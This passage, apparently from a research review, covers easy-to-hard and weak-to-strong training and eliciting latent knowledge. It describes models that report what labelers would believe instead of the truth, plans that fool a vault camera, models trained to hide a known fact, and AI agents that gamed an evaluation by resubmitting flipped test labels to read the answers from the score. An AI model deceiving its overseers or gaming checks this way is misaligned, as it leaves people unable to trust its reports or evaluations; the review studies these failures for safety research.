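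Most of these theories also leave out pretraining, which may matter more than anything in the easy data. Suppose that pretraining had made truth the larger feature in the two-feature example, ±3, and confidence the smaller one, ±1. The same easy examples and training method would then give a weight of 0.3 to truth and 0.1 to confidence, and the probe would be right on every hard problem. Its accuracy on easy problems would be 100% whichever feature was larger.

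## Learning what the labelers would say instead of what is true

Easy labels come from people, so at least two rules always fit them: report what is true, and report what a person would conclude. The previous section's fix for a misleading feature was to add easy problems on which the feature and the truth disagree. That doesn't work here, because the two rules agree on every problem that people judge correctly. This is the main objection to easy-to-hard training in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center.

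### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans produce a good video by tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. The predictor's internal computation has to reflect the tampering, or it couldn't predict the video. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

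The reporter is trained on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens, including clumsy attempts at tampering. Two different reporters would do equally well on this data. One is truthful and translates what the predictor has worked out into an answer. The other is a human simulator, which looks only at the plan and the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from them. Their answers differ once a stronger AI finds a plan that fools people, and nobody can supply the correct label for those cases.

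Similarly, a model trained on high-school physics exam questions could learn to give either correct answers or the answers a good physics teacher would give. The two could differ on the four-stars question, where the teacher might forget that the angles change for a moving observer.

### Counting the labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 easy labels. The table shows how many of them each rule fits.

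| Labels | Truthful rule | Human-simulating rule |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 mistakes, all predictable | 980 | 1,000 |
| 20 mistakes, 5 predictable | 980 | 985 |

Correct labels fit both a model that reports what is true and one that predicts what the labelers would say, but mistaken labels favor the second. They favor it only when the mistake can be predicted from the question, as with a common misconception. Careless slips can't be predicted this way, so systematic errors do more damage than random ones here too.

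Twenty mistakes can outweigh a fairly strong preference for the truth. Suppose the truthful model allows for error by giving each correct label a probability of 0.98 and each wrong one 0.02. Its total training loss is

$$-980\ln 0.98 - 20\ln 0.02 \approx 98$$

or about 141 bits, while a simulator that predicts every label has a loss of zero. A learner that trades fit against simplicity would then choose the truthful rule only if its description were at least 141 bits shorter. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the gap grows to about 1,400 bits.

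Christiano and colleagues reason similarly that if 10,000 examples are enough to train a truthful reporter, error rates well below one in 10,000 are tolerable. They are fairly optimistic about reducing or tolerating labeler mistakes, and they focus on the case where the labels are perfect.

### What might decide between the rules

With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which rule training finds more easily. A preference for simple rules seems to favor a truthful reporter, which needs to know only how the predictor represents things like diamonds, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But translating the predictor's representations into human terms might get more complicated as AI systems grow, while human reasoning doesn't. If a predictor tracked individual atoms, a reporter would need a long procedure to work out how many people are in a room. For a large enough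 predictor, simulating a person could therefore be simpler. A preference for fast rules could also favor the simulator, since looking up an answer in a huge predictor could take longer than simulating a person.

The concepts a model already has could matter more than either. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they have had a lot of practice at predicting what people would say. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with a predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people. However, Marks and Tegmark's probing experiments suggest that larger models also represent truth in a form that a simple classifier can read. A model can also use the same concept of truth for every labeler, while a simulator has to model people who make different mistakes.

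When labelers reward convincing mistakes, training favors a model that predicts what they would say over one that answers truthfully. But a model that starts out answering truthfully may never simulate its labelers, and so never get the extra reward.

Selection among plans is more worrying because, like best-of-*n* search, it finds an evaluator's rare mistakes. If one plan in 10,000 lets the diamond be stolen but would convince any person that it was safe, a system that compares 100,000 plans will find about ten such plans. A human simulator will rate all of them as safe, and the system may prefer them if fooling the camera is easier than protecting the diamond.

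None of this shows that training will usually produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues call it plausible that easy-to-hard training yields a truthful reporter, but they reject any method for which they can describe a realistic failure. Their argument therefore shows only that the method isn't guaranteed to work, and experiments are needed to find out how often this failure happens.

### Quirky models

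In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that can give the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but mistaken rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

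The researchers ranked the examples in each dataset by difficulty, using the size of the smaller number for addition. They trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's answers were unreliable. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output rather than the truth would repeat Bob's mistakes.

The best method, a logistic probe on "True" and "False" copies of each question, reached an average AUROC of 0.79 when trained on easy questions. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the easy-trained probe recovered 75% of the gap between them. This is a performance gap recovered, with Bob as the weak teacher. When the probe trained on Alice's examples of all difficulties, it recovered 89%, so the move from easy to hard questions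 accounts for part of the loss. The share recovered also varied widely between datasets, with 92% for movie and product sentiment but 40% for science exam questions.

Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar data as the best probe at any layer. This rule requires no labels for hard questions.

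These results are encouraging, but the setup is easier than the vault problem. Fine-tuning included correct answers to Alice's hard questions, so the model had practice representing the truth on them. A model trained only on human labels would not get that practice. Bob's mistakes also follow one-line rules, whereas a human simulator would reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to recover the fact was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Those models were using the fact they concealed, but a human simulator may never use the truth to answer, so this method might not bring it out.

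### Evidence from flawed human labels

Several studies show that models pick up their labelers' faults. Canavan and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on erroneous labels made models worse, and other work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing but not more accurate. Mallen and colleagues point to AI assistants that agree with users' misconceptions, which they attribute to heavy reliance on human feedback.

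In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested a task on which models do better than people. The task was to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and on 53.8% of the 48 pairs used as examples for the model. The model reached about 80% with correct labels and scored lower with the annotators' labels.

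This result shows that poor labels can hide an ability, but not that the model learned to imitate the annotators. Labels that are right 53.8% of the time are close to coin flips, and under the rule for random errors given earlier, 48 of them are worth less than one clean label. Detecting imitation would require checking whether the model repeated the annotators' particular mistakes, and the researchers don't report such a check.

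They also found a way to do without human labels. Their method searches for a set of labels *D* that makes sense to the model as a whole, by maximizing

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - I(D)$$

where *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as judging each of two posts more likely than the other to be by a man, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A high score means that the model can predict each label from the rest. On the blog posts, this method reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for correct labels.

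On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the method reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for correct labels. Its labels should have done badly there if the model's most coherent concept had been "what people tend to believe". This is evidence that the method can recover what is true even when many people believe otherwise, at least where plenty of published text corrects the misconception. The method also beat crowdsourced labels, 68.0% to 65.5%, at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. But the answer key for that task was a majority vote of four people, so a high score could reflect either which response is better or which one people prefer.

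### Signs of a human simulator

The clearest sign that a model has learned what its labelers would say is that it repeats their known mistakes. Suppose better experts find 100 four-option questions that the original labelers got wrong. A truthful model that is right on 90 of them, and whose errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, would match the labelers' wrong answer on about three. A human simulator, which predicts the labelers' answers, would match it on most. A moderately high number of matches could also mean that the questions mislead people and models alike. The test also can't detect a model that simulates the better experts.

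Comparing a model's answers across situations can also show signs that it has learned what labelers would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two vaults with identical camera views, one with the diamond in place and one with a hacked camera. A human simulator gives the same answer for both. In another case, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, more quickly on each attempt. A simulator reports every theft until the screen goes up between two frames, then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe. A truthful reporter's answer barely changes, because little has changed in the room.

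A simulator can also produce odd correlations. Suppose that some harmless-looking action lets the thief disable the camera, and people don't know this. The predictor gives the diamond a 50% chance of looking safe after this action, almost always because of tampering. A person who thinks tampering and a successful defense are equally likely would divide that 50% evenly between them. A simulator would therefore report a 25% chance of each and almost no chance of both, whereas a truthful reporter would report a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of a successful defense. People could notice that the simulator treats the two events as competing explanations, even though they have little to do with each other.

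A model's internal states may also provide a warning. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy examples, then flagged examples whose probe outputs were unusual by comparison. This distinguished Bob's hard examples from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But the detector learns what is normal from truthful behavior, so it would have no baseline if the model had simulated people throughout training.

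### Remedies and their weaknesses

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train a truthful reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those that avoided the failures it had already listed. It then described new ways that many of them could fail. The table includes ideas from the contest and from the original report.

| Remedy | Reason to expect it to help | Known weakness |
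|---|---|---|
| Let the person who planned the tampering supply the label | The label is right even when an observer would be fooled | A model can simulate a more thorough observer, and still miss tampering that no person understands |
| Give labelers AI assistance | People can label harder cases correctly | A model can simulate an assisted labeler |
| Penalize slow reporters | Looking up a fact should be faster than simulating a person | In a very large predictor, it may be slower |
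| Penalize reliance on the predicted video | A truthful reporter needs only what happens in the room | Once the camera is disabled, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Penalize abrupt changes in answers | Simulators change their answer when people stop noticing | A small change in a model's internal state, such as an added "not", can mean a large change in the world |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system | The truth carries more information about the situation | The reporter can pass information through its choice of wording |

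Christiano and colleagues would also train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. Only one reporter has to detect the tampering. The method fails if they all miss the same tampering, or if training rewards some of them for reporting it.

A developer can address labeler mistakes by penalizing an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, using an AI critic to point out possible errors, or rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter's behavior. These remedies reduce the simulator's advantage in the count above, but they can't give the truthful rule an advantage when the labels contain no mistakes.

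Training without human labels avoids the labelers' mistakes, but it also removes the only indication of what the model is supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues tested their label-free method on pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. If people supply the training labels for that persona, it could also learn to say what those people would say.

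Developers can already try the first remedy in the table on code. A programmer who plants a subtle bug knows it is there even if every reviewer misses it, so the programmer's label is correct where a simulated reviewer's would be wrong. These examples favor the truthful rule over simulating an ordinary reviewer, but only for the kinds of bug that a programmer can think of.

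## Combining easy labels with weak supervision and other oversight

A developer who plants bugs in code knows the correct labels even when the bugs would fool a reviewer, but most hard problems have no author who knows the answer in advance. The sources of supervision that are easier to obtain each have limitations.

| Source | Covers the hard problems? | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for easy problems | No | They don't show what changes as problems get harder |
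| Labels from a weaker model or person | Yes | Many are wrong, often in a pattern |
| The model's own consistency | Yes | It may track a feature other than truth |

Combining easy labels with weak supervision can help if the two sources have different flaws. Easy labels could teach the model that truth is the feature that matters, while hard problems, even badly labeled, show it the kind of problem it will face. But the two sources can also share a flaw. High-school physics labels don't cover relativity, and a weak teacher that ignores relativity would mislabel the four-stars question, so both sources would train the model toward the same wrong rule.

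### Weak-to-strong training

Training on weak labels for this purpose began with the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues. Their weak teacher, a small model from the GPT-4 family, trained on correct labels for half of each dataset and labeled the other half for a larger student. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gives the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

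$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 50%.

The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero with the smallest teachers to above 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On the human preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10%.

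PGR doesn't account for how well the student would do without training. On chess, some students of very weak teachers scored below the same model untrained, so a student can have a positive PGR even though training made it worse.

To discourage students from copying mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

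Here *f* is the student's probability that a claim is true, *f_w* is the teacher's, and *f̂* is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the student's probability is far from the target. The weight α rises from 0 to as much as 0.75 early in training. Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and the student gives it 20%, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18, so the student stays close to its own answer.

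This method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It sets the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as true, which suits balanced test sets but not a task such as finding rare malicious commands.

Another method, bootstrapping, has the smallest model label data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for a still larger one. With two intermediate models, this improved PGR on chess, especially for the largest students, but it brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. Training the student first on the conversations, ignoring which responses people preferred, raised PGR on reward modeling by roughly 10 to 20 points without any extra labels.

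### Errors a student can copy

A weak teacher tends to be right on easy examples and wrong on hard ones. Burns and colleagues point out that a strong student can learn this systematic error, so they also tried training on easy examples alone. The results, described earlier, were mixed, because dropping the hard examples removes the error pattern but also removes the examples closest to the target.

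They tested how much the pattern of label errors matters, using probes on a set of science questions. The teacher probe used only some of the numbers in a model's activations and the student probe used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student improved little on its teacher. When they instead trained the student on labels flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, it did substantially better than its labels.

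In a more extreme test, every prompt included a sentence stating the weak teacher's label, which made copying it trivial. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from around 80% to 4.6% with it.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did. This may not hold for human teachers, because language models have been trained far more to predict humans. Burns and colleagues list this among the reasons their results may be too optimistic.

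Copying also increases during training. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the correct answers peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping based on agreement with the weak labels. A small set of verified hard answers could therefore be worth collecting just to decide when to stop.

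### An automated search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. On a chat task, where the model judges which of two responses is better, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own ideas and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

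The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scorer that used the correct answers. The test answers therefore guided the search, even though none appeared in the training labels. The agents also found shortcuts, which the next section covers.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it was about double the human-tuned result. The runner-up, which relied on the student's answers before training, recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. Those answers were much weaker on code.

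The coding set is also a partial test of easy-to-hard generalization. Its training problems are easy to medium, and its test problems include a separate group rated medium-hard to very hard. The reported score combines this group with the other test problems, so it doesn't show how much worse the method did on the harder group.

Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and measured a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. The method corrects the weak labels using the untrained model's own preferences between two responses, and the researchers found those preferences too faint on production data to correct much. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but it scored 0.78 in the full study, where another method holds the record of 0.97.

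One of the agents' methods resembles an easy-to-hard curriculum built from weak labels. It ranks the training examples by the weak teacher's confidence and trains the student for two passes on the more confident half. It then continues training for three passes over all the data at half the learning rate, so that the noisier labels change the student less. It recovered 0.68 of the gap on the chat task.

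The teacher's confidence is an imperfect substitute for clean easy labels, because a confident teacher can still be wrong. The examples it is most confident about may not be the most useful either. Another of the agents' methods favored examples on which the teacher was moderately unsure and whose labels fit the student's internal representations, and it recovered 0.75. This idea is close to the overlap account of Shin and colleagues. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels their teachers were most confident about, which helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but no longer helped at 70% to 80%.

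### Adding weak hard labels to correct easy ones

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the combination most directly in *EnsemW2S*. They trained weak models on correct labels for easy questions, then had them answer the hard ones. A stronger student trained on both the correct easy labels and the weak models' answers to the hard questions. Up to five weak models labeled the hard questions together, each trained with more weight on the parts of answers that earlier models had got wrong. The table gives accuracy on hard questions, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student.

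| Supervision | Mathematics | ARC (school science) | QuaRTz (qualitative reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weak teacher, by itself | 33.0% | 43.0% | 81.0% |
| Student, easy labels only | 49.0% | 45.4% | 82.5% |
| Student, plus one teacher's hard labels | 55.9% | 45.4% | 83.3% |
| Student, plus combined teachers' hard labels | 59.7% | 46.7% | 85.7% |
| Student, correct hard labels | 60.9% | 51.2% | 87.5% |

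The combined teachers closed about 90% of the gap left by the easy-only student on mathematics, 64% on QuaRTz and 22% on ARC. A single teacher gave no improvement on ARC.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the mathematics result. The teacher was right on only a third of the hard questions, so a seven-point gain from its labels is surprisingly large. Also, according to the paper's text, combining teachers beats using one by 1.17 points, but its table implies 3.9. The 1.17 may be a mix-up, since it matches the gap between the best student and the one trained on correct hard labels. The improvements on the other two sets are smaller but consistent with the text.

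### Filtering the weak labels

An evaluator trained on easy problems could also screen the weak labels and discard those it judges wrong. As an invented example, suppose 70% of the weak labels are right, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The accepted labels are then 81% right. The remaining errors are fewer but more alike, because they are all errors the evaluator accepts, and this makes them easier for a model trained on the labels to copy.

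No published experiment seems to test exactly this scheme. Sun and colleagues used their reward models to score a generator's solutions, not a weaker teacher's labels. *Trust Functions*, covered earlier, filtered weak labels, but not with an evaluator trained on easier problems. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) comes close in a different setting, where a language model fills in the inputs to a software tool. It trains a linear probe on a small set of labeled requests, has the model answer a large unlabeled set, and uses the probe to choose which of those answers to train on. The two sets differ in whether they are labeled, not in difficulty.

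The student model's own consistency can also help filter weak labels. One method from the agents' search, with a PGR of 0.93, runs contrast-consistent search on the student's activations to get a second prediction for each example. If the probe and the weak teacher agree, the example gets a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, its weight drops sharply, because at least one of them is wrong. The method uses no easy labels, and it would miss errors caused by a feature that misleads both the probe and the teacher.

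Easy labels could guard against distracting features. The joint probe of Canavan and colleagues, which combined easy labels with consistency on hard problems, only partly did so. But its easy labels all came from number comparisons, and nobody has reported the same test with varied easy labels or with fine-tuning.

Easy labels could also be used in the label search that Wen and colleagues ran on the blog posts. The search starts from a few randomly labeled examples, then labels or relabels one example at a time, favoring those logically connected to examples it has already labeled. A developer could instead start it from correct easy labels and hold them fixed. This is untested, but it might have steered the search toward the intended question in cases such as the poems about the sun.

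### Specialists who can only rule out answers

People who can't answer a hard question may still know that one answer is wrong. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate a model's accuracy. For each question with *K* options, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the option gets a "complementary label."

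A model that answers correctly never picks the ruled-out option. A model that answers wrongly picks it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options and *q* at 90%, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

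Complementary labels carry much less information than ordinary labels. With *K* answer options and accuracy *A*, it takes *n*(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) complementary labels to match the precision of *n* ordinary ones. Matching 100 ordinary labels takes 386 complementary labels with four options and 70% accuracy, and 7,100 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

The estimate is also sensitive to specialists' mistakes. Suppose 2% of the "no" labels rule out the correct answer. A perfect model would then avoid the ruled-out option 98% of the time, and the formula would give it an accuracy of 94% with four options and 70% with 16.

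Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on existing benchmarks by generating complementary labels from the known answers, so no specialists took part. On MMLU-Pro, 300 such labels gave an average estimate of 77.0%, compared with 78.0% from the full answer key. The standard error was about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for 300 ordinary labels. Combining a few ordinary labels with many complementary ones generally gave the steadiest estimates.

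They also used the estimate as something like a training signal. A program searched for better ways to organize a language model's work on a problem and kept the arrangements with the highest estimated accuracy. These arrangements beat hand-designed ones on graduate science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. But the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better, and the search didn't change the model's parameters. The method is limited to multiple-choice questions and problems that people can recast as multiple choice. For example, people can recast the search for a bug's source by asking the engineers for each component whether the bug comes from their part.

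Nobody has combined these labels with easy-to-hard training. The obvious use would be to train a model on easy questions, then have specialists rule out options on a sample of hard ones to check whether the model is still accurate on them.

### Debate and decomposition at the hard end

Debate has two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) used it to improve weak labels. One model argued that an answer to a science question was right, and another that it was wrong. The weak teacher read their final explanations and labeled the answer, and a strong student trained on those labels. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains from this approach as limited.

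*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate while training a model on rewards from an AI judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were most reliable when it read a solution, an opponent's reply and a rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. With a stronger judge, the rebuttal made no difference. Debate may therefore be most useful where the judge can't solve the problem, although the weak judge still did worse than the stronger one when both read the same two turns.

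Decomposition breaks a hard problem into parts that people can label. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompting a model to solve easier subproblems first let it handle problems harder than its examples, with perfect accuracy on some tasks that involved translating sentences into formal commands. These experiments used decomposition to produce answers and didn't cover using it to check answers from a model trained on easy problems.

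In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike proposes several ways to pair the two. People could judge debates, and a strong model trained on their judgments could judge new debates. A reward model trained on human labels for the smallest subtasks could supervise the rest. Developers would use assisted evaluation where it works and rely on generalization only where it doesn't. Leike reports no experiments on these proposals, and describes trusting generalization on problems nobody can check as a "leap of faith".

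Occasional resource-intensive checks would reduce a developer's reliance on untested generalization from easy to hard problems. If debate or decomposition finds no mistakes in 100 randomly chosen hard answers, the true error rate is probably below 3%, provided the check catches every mistake. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 5%. The developer can estimate the catch rate by planting answers known to be wrong, but a capable model's own mistakes may be harder to catch.

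## Checking results when no one knows the right answers

In every experiment so far, the researchers scored the model with correct answers to the hard problems. A developer who uses easy-to-hard training because those answers don't exist can't do this, so a model that fails on the hard problems can look just like one that succeeds. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure may go unnoticed until it becomes a catastrophe.

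### Stand-ins for the real task

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, analyzes this difficulty for developers who want AI systems to do safety research. It distinguishes the true task, which people can't judge reliably, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. In the paper's example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that learns to predict those results may well learn what drives models' behavior. But if the tests measure honesty badly, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments.

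Training on a proxy is therefore only as trustworthy as the evidence that the proxy tracks the true task. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to get that evidence. One is a theory of generalization good enough to predict the transfer, which nobody has yet. The other is a better way to judge the true task, such as debate or decomposition. A developer with a reliable judge could train on its verdicts, but training on the proxy and using the judge only to check the result may take fewer resources.

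They also reject a common argument for optimism, that models already write well even though good writing has no exact criteria. People can recognize good writing, so developers can train on their judgments. Models' success at writing therefore doesn't show that training on checkable tasks carries over to tasks nobody can judge.

Most of the practical checks below look for hard problems that someone, or some program, can mark.

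### Hiding labels that exist

The standard experiment hides known labels and uses them only for scoring. It shows whether a method works on problems about as hard as the ones scored, provided the model hasn't seen those problems before.

That condition is getting harder to meet. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test set, with their answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K, 35% of GPQA's main set and 7% of MMLU. The other three models reproduced at most about 5% of GSM8K and none of GPQA. When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, and its average over 20 benchmarks went from the highest of the four to the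 lowest.

This correction may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions. A low count doesn't prove that a model is clean, because the researchers counted only exact copies, and a model can memorize an answer without reciting the question.

Contamination can push SGR toward 100%, because examples of any difficulty may prompt a model to recite memorized answers. For example, if a model has memorized the answers to 80 of 100 hard questions, easy and hard examples alike may prompt it to recite those 80.

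| Training | Memorized questions right (of 80) | New questions right (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Easy examples | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Hard examples | 80 | 10 | 90 |

SGR over all 100 questions is 44/50, or 88%. On the new questions it is 2/8, or 25%.

A model can also score well by exploiting patterns in how researchers built the dataset. Suppose 80% of the sampled solutions to easy problems are correct, but only 30% of the solutions to hard problems are. A judge that approves every solution to an easy problem and rejects every solution to a hard one is right 75% of the time on an even mix of the two, without checking any mathematics. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level in the coding set for their automated weak-to-strong search.

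The AI agents in that search found other shortcuts, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On the mathematics set, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so the agents could label solutions by counting answers.
- On the coding set, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
- They wrote and ran tests on the code, which gave them labels without using the weak teacher or the strong student.
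- They tried many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used that model to train the next.
- They changed the label on a single test example, resubmitted, and saw from the score which label was right.

Limiting the number of submissions stopped the last two only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on different data didn't reliably expose the shortcuts either. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding sets also did well on the held-out sets meant to test generalization. The held-out coding set consisted of harder problems, so a shortcut can pass an easy-to-hard test. Wen and colleagues recommend trying any new method on entirely new datasets.

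Human researchers can also leak hard labels into an experiment. Several studies covered earlier used them to choose when to stop training or which layer to probe, so their reported accuracy is somewhat optimistic.

### Problems that experts can judge and the supervisors can't

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experimenting on tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist can't. Non-specialists would label the problems they can handle, the model would train on those labels, and specialists would mark its answers to the rest. This imitates the real situation more closely than a split by school grade, because the non-specialists really can't mark the hard problems.

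Specialists' mistakes make the results less reliable, just as noisy labels weaken training. If their answer key has random errors on 20% of four-option questions, detecting a given difference between two models takes nearly twice as many questions. If the errors follow a pattern, the better model can score lower.

A good result would also be weaker evidence about problems that defeat the specialists, because the pretraining data contains no expert answers to those.

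### Extending the accuracy curve

A developer can measure accuracy at several gaps between training and test difficulty, then extrapolate to problems no one can grade. But different curves can fit the same measurements and give different predictions. Suppose training on easy problems raises accuracy by 10, 8 and 6 points when the test problems are one, two and three levels harder. A straight line through these gains predicts no gain at six levels. A curve that loses a fifth of the gain at each level gives 10, 8 and 6.4 points at the first three levels and predicts a gain of about 3 points at six. Telling the two curves apart would require measuring the third gain to within a fraction of a point.

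The gain can also become a loss, as it sometimes did when Kordi and colleagues tested models on problems far from their training difficulty. A curve that levels off at zero would not show these losses.

The difficulty measure on the horizontal axis is also uncertain. Kordi and colleagues compared answer length with the question's difficulty for language models and found a correlation of 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. Longer answers therefore tended to go with harder questions on MATH but slightly easier ones on MMLU-Pro. A trend that is smooth under one measure of difficulty may disappear under another.

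The most serious objection to extrapolating accuracy is that a human simulator, a model that predicts what its labelers would say, is accurate wherever they are. Its accuracy could therefore stay flat up to the hardest level people can mark and drop immediately afterward. Developers can test for such a drop by having non-specialists supply the training labels and specialists mark the test, which measures accuracy past the point where the non-specialists start making mistakes. They can then fit the trend on the lower levels and check whether it predicts accuracy at the level above.

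### Questions answered after the training cutoff

New questions avoid much of the contamination problem because models can't have trained on answers that didn't exist yet. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on mathematics contests as they take place. Many models did 10% to 20% better than expected on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which suggests they had trained on its problems.

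Bowkis and colleagues propose the same approach for research. A developer could take a project that finished after a model's training cutoff, give the model the early notes, and compare its conclusions with what the researchers found. More such projects would be available for testing older, weaker models, though results from those models may not carry over to the strongest ones. Hase and colleagues also recommend private or newly collected test sets for easy-to-hard experiments.

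Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can be a misleading way to measure contamination. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on forecasting questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, a pattern that auditors usually read as contamination. It appeared here because models have more information about the period close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this effect from memorization, however many questions there are.

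An outside reference can separate memorization from the ordinary fading of knowledge over time. One option is to check for a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to use a comparison model that has not memorized any of the answers. If the tested model's average error rises by 0.08 from the questions before its cutoff to those after it, and the comparison model's rises by 0.05 on the same questions, the estimated effect of memorization is the difference, 0.03. This assumes that ordinary knowledge fades in the same way in both models. A comparison model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge would have less accuracy to lose, which would make the estimate too high.

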